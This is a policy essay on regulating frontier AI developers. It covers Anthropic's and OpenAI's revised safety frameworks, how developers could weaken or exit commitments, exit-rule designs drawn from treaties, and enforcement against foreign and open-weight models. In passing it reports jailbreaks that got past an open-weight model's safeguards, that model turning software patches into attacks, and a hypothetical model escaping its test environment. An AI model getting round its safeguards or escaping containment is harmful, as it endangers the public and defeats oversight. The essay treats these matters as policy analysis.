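Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic's old wording below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and its new wording comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December. OpenAI's new wording comes from *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

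| Subject | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training and release | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Plans that Anthropic expects to achieve whatever rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic: future safeguards | Required safeguards for each level of capability | A roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
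| OpenAI: a rival's dangerous release | No exception for rivals' conduct | "we may adjust our requirements" |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. The original 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

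Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise was that one company can't control the total risk. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

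Critics replied that Anthropic had changed the nature of the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so in the policy from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had basically given up on hard commitments. But he preferred an open change to a silent breach later, and especially to a silent change just before a release.

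Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it supports binding its rivals at least as much as dropping the promise. Anthropic writes that outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. It also concedes that the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that pauses, had not yet arisen.

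The rewrite strengthened some parts of the policy. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has an outside reviewer check each year whether it followed its own procedures. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. These additions are useful, but a regulator should still treat the rewrite as a withdrawal, because reporting on a dangerous model doesn't prevent the company from going ahead with it.

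### The first test of the new policy

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the relevant part of the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

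Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold on 8 July, a week before that date, so that AI that merely offset a slowdown from other causes would not count as doubling the pace. The company gave a technical reason and has since declared the threshold met anyway, so the change doesn't look like an evasion. But a company could redefine a threshold to postpone crossing it, so a regulator should see such changes before they take effect.

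The old policy tied a threshold of this kind to required safeguards, and promised not to train or deploy without them. Under the new one, Anthropic plans security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't have to stop. Even so, on 30 November it announced that it had suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause may be as strict as the old promise would have required, but Anthropic can now end it at any time without breaking a promise.

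### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's clause sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's poorly protected model. The company would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The company presents the clause as a way to respond to changes at the frontier.

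Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it, and also to a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, adds that OpenAI stopped treating unknown dangers as a separate category and would instead revise the framework when it discovers them.

The clause's main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. Suppose the illustrative developer has the same clause and promises 60 days of safety work, and a rival releases a similar model after 20 days. The developer could cut its work to 25 days, gain $1.75 billion and still be more protective than the rival. If each release had an independent 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the second would roughly double the total risk, though the developer might argue that a second dangerous model makes little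 difference.

Anthropic's new policy also contains promises that depend on rivals, but they work the other way round. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay them until it can make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that every competitor close to matching them has contained its catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until it has contained its own risk equally well. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

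OpenAI's clause keeps the duty in force unless the company shows that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's two promises to delay take effect only when the company has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither of Anthropic's promises would apply, which is when a delay would be most expensive and perhaps most needed.

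A regulator should allow escape clauses, since a developer may refuse to promise anything without one. It could let a developer use a clause only after the regulator had checked the evidence about the rival, and end the exception after 60 days unless the developer proved its case again. The regulator should use those 60 days to make the rival fix its model, which would remove the reason for the exception.

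### Late reports and missed tests

In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, which includes safety results, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Critics answered that the public could already use the model, so the report was missing when people most needed it.

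In a smaller lapse, Anthropic finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The delay matters little, and few outsiders would have known about it if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. But Anthropic was able to extend its own deadline after missing it. A regulator could have waived any fine for the delay and decided separately whether a six-month interval was safe.

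The arguments over OpenAI's safeguards show why a regulator should settle small disputes early. One arose in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

### Weakening a framework just before a release

Both SB 53 and RAISE let a large developer change its safety framework, but if the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The wording is the same in the statute published by the State of California and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Neither law requires advance notice or a regulator's approval, and neither sets a minimum level of safety.

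Suppose the illustrative developer's framework requires two months of safety work. The day before a release, it publishes a new version that requires two weeks and justifies the change with a paragraph about competition. It then releases the model and the report on risk assessments that both laws require by that date. This is probably lawful as long as the developer makes no false statements. The change is worth about $2.3 billion, and customers learn of it a day before they can buy the model.

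Delaying publication is riskier. Read literally, the 30-day rule lets the developer change its framework in private, release the model and publish the new version four weeks later. But the developer must also comply with the framework and publish it, and a court could find that leaving the old version online misled the public. The exemption for good-faith statements makes the outcome uncertain, and a developer that lost would pay at most $1 million for a first violation. Changing the text shouldn't excuse the developer for tests it had already skipped under the old version, although neither law states this expressly.

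A developer may also be able to avoid the amendment rule. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so a company can call a change a clarification. Fortune reported that OpenAI explained its narrower reading of its safeguards in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework was right, the explanation in effect amended the framework on the day of release. A developer can also call a release experimental. New York's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with others mainly for development or evaluation, but a public launch to paying customers would be hard to fit within that exception.

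OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps its stronger promises out of the document it writes for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. If only the legal document counts as a "framework" under the statute, a company can weaken the other document without triggering the 30-day rule. Anthropic may have done this in its February rewrite. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

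New York could improve its rule somewhat without a new law. The office that administers RAISE may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. It could probably use this power to require 30 days' notice before a developer changes its framework, but it has no clear authority to forbid the change.

### Rules for leaving

International treaties offer several models for exit rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice before leaving, and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, weeks after international inspectors had demanded access to two suspicious sites, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was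 leaving after all and said it needed to give only one more day's notice, since it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

A regulator can avoid this by making a developer that suspends its notice restart the notice period. It should also require the developer to give specific reasons in public. "Competition has increased" would not be enough. The developer should state which clause it can no longer keep, what has changed and what it will do instead, so that rivals and customers can check the explanation.

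A developer shouldn't be able to withdraw or weaken its promise while the regulator is investigating whether it broke that promise. The International Criminal Court has a similar rule. In March 2018, the Philippines gave notice that it was leaving the court, a month after the prosecutor began to examine killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. Its exit took effect a year later, but the court kept the case, and in 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte on the court's warrant. For AI developers, the restriction should cover only the clauses under investigation and end after six months unless a court extends it. Otherwise a regulator could hold a developer to its promises indefinitely by never closing the investigation.

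Some duties have to continue after a developer withdraws. A model trained under a promise is just as dangerous after the developer leaves, so the old safeguards should cover it for as long as the developer uses or sells it. They should also cover any model whose training began before the withdrawal notice expired. The developer should keep its test records for five years, so the regulator can still punish earlier breaches.

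Once the notice expires, the developer should automatically fall under a default standard set by law. The AI Act already provides one for a company that leaves the EU code, but a company that left the White House accord would be bound only by whatever state law required.

Rejoining the commitments should take a developer longer than leaving them. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, 30 days after it applied. If a developer could return that quickly, it could leave before each release and rejoin afterwards. Before it regains benefits such as a safe harbour, a returning developer should complete the safety work it skipped on models it released while outside, pass an independent audit and wait six months.

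Exit rules for developers can be much stricter than those in treaties, because a legislature can keep a company under a safety law without its consent, while no higher authority can force a state to stay in a treaty. The rules also have to work faster, because a developer with a finished model can release it the day it withdraws, whereas North Korea took more than three years to go from its second announcement of withdrawal to its first nuclear test.

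### Notice given 30 days before a release

Suppose the illustrative developer will finish training a model on 1 June and has promised 60 days of safety work after that. On 2 May it gives notice that it is leaving. It wants to release the model on 1 June without doing any of the work.

| Exit rule | Earliest release | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 30 days' notice | 1 June | $3 billion |
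| 60 days' notice | 1 July | $1.5 billion |
| 90 days' notice | 31 July | Nothing |
| Old duties survive for models already in training | 31 July | Nothing |

A 90-day notice period works here only because the developer was slow to give notice. If it had done so on 2 March, the notice would have expired on 31 May and it could have released the model the next day. Surviving duties close this gap, since the model was in training before the notice expired. With both rules in force, events could go as follows:

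- On 2 May the developer gives notice and publishes its reasons. The regulator confirms that no investigation is open and records which models are in training.
- On 16 May the regulator publishes its reply. It accepts that one of the promised tests is obsolete and approves a replacement, but rejects the rest of the developer's reasons.
- On 1 June training ends. The developer starts the 60 days of safety work and may not release the model. If it releases the model anyway, the regulator treats this as a breach by a member.
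- On 31 July the notice expires. The model has passed its tests, so the developer releases it.
- From 1 August any new training run falls under the legal default. If the default requires six weeks of safety work, the developer saves 18 days on its next model, or $0.9 billion.

A developer can still gain by withdrawing, but only on models it hasn't begun to train, and its competitors have three months to decide whether to withdraw too. To remove the remaining gain, legislators would have to raise the legal minimum, because no exit rule can make up for a low one.

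### Whether strict exit rules discourage promises

A developer may decide not to promise anything if leaving would be hard. Suppose the illustrative developer sees a one-in-five chance that a rival's release will raise the yearly cost of its promise from $3 billion to $5 billion. If it had to stay for a full year after that, its expected extra cost would be up to $0.4 billion, and membership would have to be worth that much more to attract it. With 90 days' notice, that falls to about $0.1 billion. Duties that continue after withdrawal add to this cost, but moderate exit rules should drive away few developers that meant to keep their promises.

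The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a right to leave can encourage states to accept deeper commitments, because it insures them against a bad bargain. This supports giving developers a clear way to withdraw, but withdrawal should carry conditions. If a developer can drop its promise just before a release, its rivals have little reason to show restraint in return.

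The behaviour of AI companies supports the objection more strongly than the arithmetic does. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their more ambitious plans out of their legal documents. If every voluntary promise carried a long notice period and a heavy penalty, companies would probably publish fewer promises, and the public would learn less about how the companies work.

A regulator can limit this effect by matching the exit rules to what the developer receives for its promise. The full rules should apply to the legal minimum and to any promise that earns the developer a safe harbour, a public contract or lighter inspection. If a developer promises more than the law requires and gets nothing from the government in return, it should only have to publish any change, and the reasons for it, before the change takes effect.

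## Reach developers abroad and open-weight models

A regulator can collect a fine only from a company with assets it can reach, and can inspect a data centre only on its own territory. A developer with no office, assets or licence in the country escapes both. The regulator's remaining options depend on whether the developer sells in the country and whether it has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

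| Case | What the regulator can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm that sells in the country | Conditions on market access | The firm can abandon a small market |
| A foreign firm that doesn't sell there | Duties on local companies that use its models, chip export controls, agreements with its government | Its models can cause harm across the border without a sale |
| An open-weight model already downloaded | Duties on hosts and business users | Nobody can recall the copies |

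### A foreign firm that sells in the country

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer based outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, the representative must resign and tell the office. Developers of open-weight models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model carries systemic risk. The representative gives the regulator a local source of evidence but probably couldn't pay a $1.5 billion fine.

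South Korea and Italy tried to enforce privacy rules against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. South Korea's regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy. When Italy's regulator sent questions, DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model.

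Whether a developer complies or leaves depends largely on the size of the regulator's market. Suppose the illustrative developer is foreign and earns a quarter of its $50 billion revenue in the regulator's territory. At 36 cents of profit per dollar of sales, exclusion would cost $4.5 billion a year. Complying would cost about $3.2 billion, including the risk of false sanctions, so the developer would comply. If the territory supplied less than about 18% of its revenue, it would do better to leave. Few countries alone supply that much of a foreign developer's revenue, which is a good reason for smaller countries to set a joint standard.

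The threat of exclusion also has to deter cheating. At the usual detection rates, the regulator would have to shut the developer out for about 2.4 years to impose the necessary $10.7 billion loss.

The developer could also do the safety work only for the local release. Delaying sales by two months only in this territory would cost it about $0.75 billion, and the untested model would be on sale in the rest of the world. A criminal abroad could then use it to attack a local hospital. The regulator should therefore make market access depend on how the developer trains and tests the model everywhere, even though foreign governments may object to such a far-reaching rule.

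### A foreign firm that stays away

When a foreign developer sells nothing in the country, the government can put the safety duties on local companies that bring its models in. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the developer's AI Act duties. It usually won't have the original test records, so it will probably choose another model. This works well on companies with assets to lose, but it doesn't stop a hacker abroad from using the model against those companies.

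Chip export controls can affect a developer that sells nothing in the country imposing them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. New capacity doubles every nine months worldwide, so China, which installs about a seventh as much as the United States, is roughly two years behind it in computing.

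China's best models are only months behind America's, so a model's quality doesn't depend only on computing power. Chinese developers can use chips more efficiently, rent computing power in other countries and train on the output of American models. Smugglers also get around the export controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

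The existing chip export controls would need a different design to improve safety. They restrict China because it is a rival, so a Chinese developer that passed every safety test still couldn't buy the restricted chips freely. A government that wanted to reward safety would have to offer chips to foreign developers that let inspectors in. That offer would be hard to defend in Washington because the chips also have military uses, and it would become less valuable as China learned to make better chips.

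A government can restrict access to models as well. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such an order can keep a dangerous ability from foreign attackers for a while, but it also blocks citizens of allied countries and doesn't make foreign developers more careful.

### A model that anyone can download

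Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had few safeguards to begin with. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

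Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other research supports their concern about the model's abilities. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000.

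A regulator can order hosting sites to remove an open-weight model and forbid cloud companies from offering it. This makes the model less convenient and keeps it out of most commercial products, but a determined attacker needs only one copy. An order to recall the model would have even less effect, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

The regulator has more power before the weights are published, if the developer is within its reach. It should test an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It could also make the developer offer the model through the developer's own servers for three months before releasing the weights, so that the developer could still withdraw the model if someone found a serious problem.

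An outright ban on domestic open-weight releases would do less to stop attackers if they could download stronger models from abroad. In December 2026, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Banning Ergo would have left attackers with the better Chinese model, while taking a useful one from companies and researchers that want to run AI on their own machines.

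### How long a domestic standard protects

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index of AI progress 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

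The gap is wider in hacking. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated how far GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, trailed the closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

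Other tests give different estimates of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on those with private questions, but only four to six months on those with public questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests could understate the gap. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

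If a domestic law keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals, it protects the public from misuse until a foreign developer outside the law catches up. At the December gap, that would take about three months, or six to seven months if the ability is hacking. That time can be valuable. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues.

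The law's protection against accidents, by contrast, continues after a foreign rival has caught up. If a domestic model could break out of its test environment, containing it is just as useful as before.

Safety work also reduces the domestic developer's lead if it delays the release and the foreign developer doesn't wait. The cyber gap in the table is 195 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Ability | Lead with no extra delay | After a 60-day delay | After a 90-day delay |
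|---|---|---|---|
| General | 93 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| Hacking | 195 days | 135 days | 105 days |

If the follower learns by training on the leader's output, the lead shrinks by less than these figures suggest, because the follower must also wait for the release.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries can extend a standard beyond their borders by agreeing to trade in AI only with countries that enforce it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would work as follows:

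1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies. A country might have to license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. It audits each country to see whether the country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. National regulators inspect their own companies, which reduces the danger that foreign inspectors will learn trade secrets.
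3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and models to those countries.
4. After a transition period, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements: every member would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under the proposal, a member that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified country would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version of the agreement could unravel if a few large markets left.

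A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its companies for it. That would make joining cheaper and leave careless developers fewer places to avoid inspection. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its armed forces.

Testing is another obstacle. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify that a model is safe. Certifying a country is easier, because auditors can check whether its regulator has legal powers, enough staff and a record of inspections. But a certified country could still approve a dangerous model if nobody knew how to test for the danger.

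The proposal also needs the United States and China, or at least one of them, because countries that make few chips and frontier models have little to withhold from those that make many. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and add members later, and that the most advanced countries could have reserved seats on the board. Those seats would make it easier for the large powers to join, but would also help them block findings against themselves.

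### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, its members could not import the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, they also stopped exporting these chemicals to those countries and importing products that contained them. A country that hadn't joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

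Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the world has eliminated about 99% of its use of the controlled chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gave the trade threat much of the credit. It also helped that members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs and that chemical companies found substitutes. Trager and colleagues note that American industry supported the treaty partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. Careful AI developers have a similar interest.

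The comparison with AI is weakest for the most ambitious part of the proposal, a ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The treaty's members had the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that banning those goods wasn't feasible. An AI agreement should therefore begin with models and the services that run on them, and leave out ordinary goods.

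Cheating is also easier to hide than it is under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of one banned CFC than it would have if every country had complied, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air monitoring can't detect a secret training run. Inspectors might notice its electricity use or chip purchases, but only if they knew where to look.

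### Port inspections

Shipowners can register a ship in a country with lax rules, but the ship still has to dock where their customers are. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off the French coast. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors check a ship's papers and condition, and can detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from all the region's ports.

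The main shipping treaties require port authorities to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries, so a shipowner gains little by registering in a country that refused to sign. Inspectors under the European agreement detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and about 3% in 2019. Other safety rules and the way inspectors chose ships also changed over that period, so the decline doesn't show how much effect the inspections had.

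This is the best of the three precedents for dealing with a foreign developer that sells in the country, because the regulator can apply the same tests to domestic and foreign models without waiting for any foreign government to agree. It helps much less with developers that don't sell there. Even ships can avoid strict ports, and tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have done so by sailing to countries that accept them.

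A regulator that blocks an AI model also lacks the port authority's strongest advantage, which is physically holding the ship. A detained ship earns nothing until it is repaired, whereas a model blocked in one country keeps earning money in every other. An inspector can find a corroded hull in a day but may need weeks to find a hidden ability in a model. Developers can also release a model's weights for the public to copy for free, which shipowners cannot do with a ship.

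### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger penalty for non-members in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member of his club would maintain a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. A uniform tariff is simple to administer, and it gives all of a non-member's exporters a reason to press their government to join.

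Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no stable club formed, because each region preferred to let the others pay for cutting emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of around 3% was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left many of them outside. No group of countries has tried the full scheme, so the evidence for it comes only from the model.

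A 3% tariff on the illustrative developer alone would give it almost no reason to comply. The tariff would cost about $0.4 billion a year on $12.5 billion of sales to members, and it would have to reach about 26% to match the $3.2 billion cost of complying. A small tariff is much more powerful if it applies to all of a country's exports. If the country sold $400 billion of goods to members, a 3% tariff would cost its exporters up to $12 billion a year, more than three such developers would spend on complying. The country's government could end the tariff by regulating its developers.

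But a government that thinks leadership in AI will decide its economic and military future may accept that cost. China and the United States have already endured much higher tariffs on each other's goods. Nordhaus's calculations also leave out retaliation, which would be likely here.

Near-complete participation achieves less for AI safety than for climate. The world gets most of the benefit of emissions cuts if 14 of 15 regions make them, but a developer in the one region without AI restraints could still release a model that causes a catastrophe, or take the lead while the others wait. A tariff that attracts most countries is therefore useful, but the club would still need separate agreements with the few countries that have frontier developers.

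### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest developers, were talking in late 2026 but had not agreed on a safety standard. They had decided at a Beijing summit in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials said the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

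In September negotiators proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Mistrust and accusations of AI theft limited the discussion, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. President Xi Jinping's subsequent summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

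The governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe these steps in almost the same words. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the channel was still in development on 12 November, and the governments planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

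Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either country to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector. The exchange on testing is more promising for enforcement, because regulators can't recognise each other's approvals until each knows how the other tests. If they eventually accepted each other's results, a developer would need to pass only once to sell in both countries.

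### Whether domestic rules hand over the lead

The Trump administration has made winning the AI race against China a central aim, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The December figures partly support this argument. The general lead was 93 days, so a 60-day wait that applied only to American developers would use up about two-thirds of it. If each developer also had to wait before using a new model to build the next, the same loss would occur with every generation, and the lead would be gone after two. The world might then depend on models from developers with weaker safeguards, and the United States would have less influence over any later agreement.

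Supporters of domestic rules can reply that the loss need not grow with each model. If a developer trains its next model while it tests the current one, 60 days of testing delays each release by 60 days in total. Some safety work also protects the lead. A foreign developer that steals a model's weights catches up immediately, so a rule that forces American companies to improve their security could protect more of the lead than it gives up. The United States would also keep its advantage in chips.

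China has also regulated companies that offer generative AI to the public since August 2023, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules focus on content and political control, so they are a poor substitute for tests of hacking or biological capabilities, but they show that the Chinese government can restrain its developers when it wants to.

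The argument about the lead is therefore a strong objection to long compulsory waits in one country alone, but a weak one to duties that take little time. A legislature could require good security, incident reports, access for evaluators and honest test records immediately, whatever China does. It could also apply the same tests to every foreign model sold in its market. It could keep the initial wait short and let the regulator lengthen it once other countries with frontier developers had accepted a similar wait and inspectors could check their compliance.
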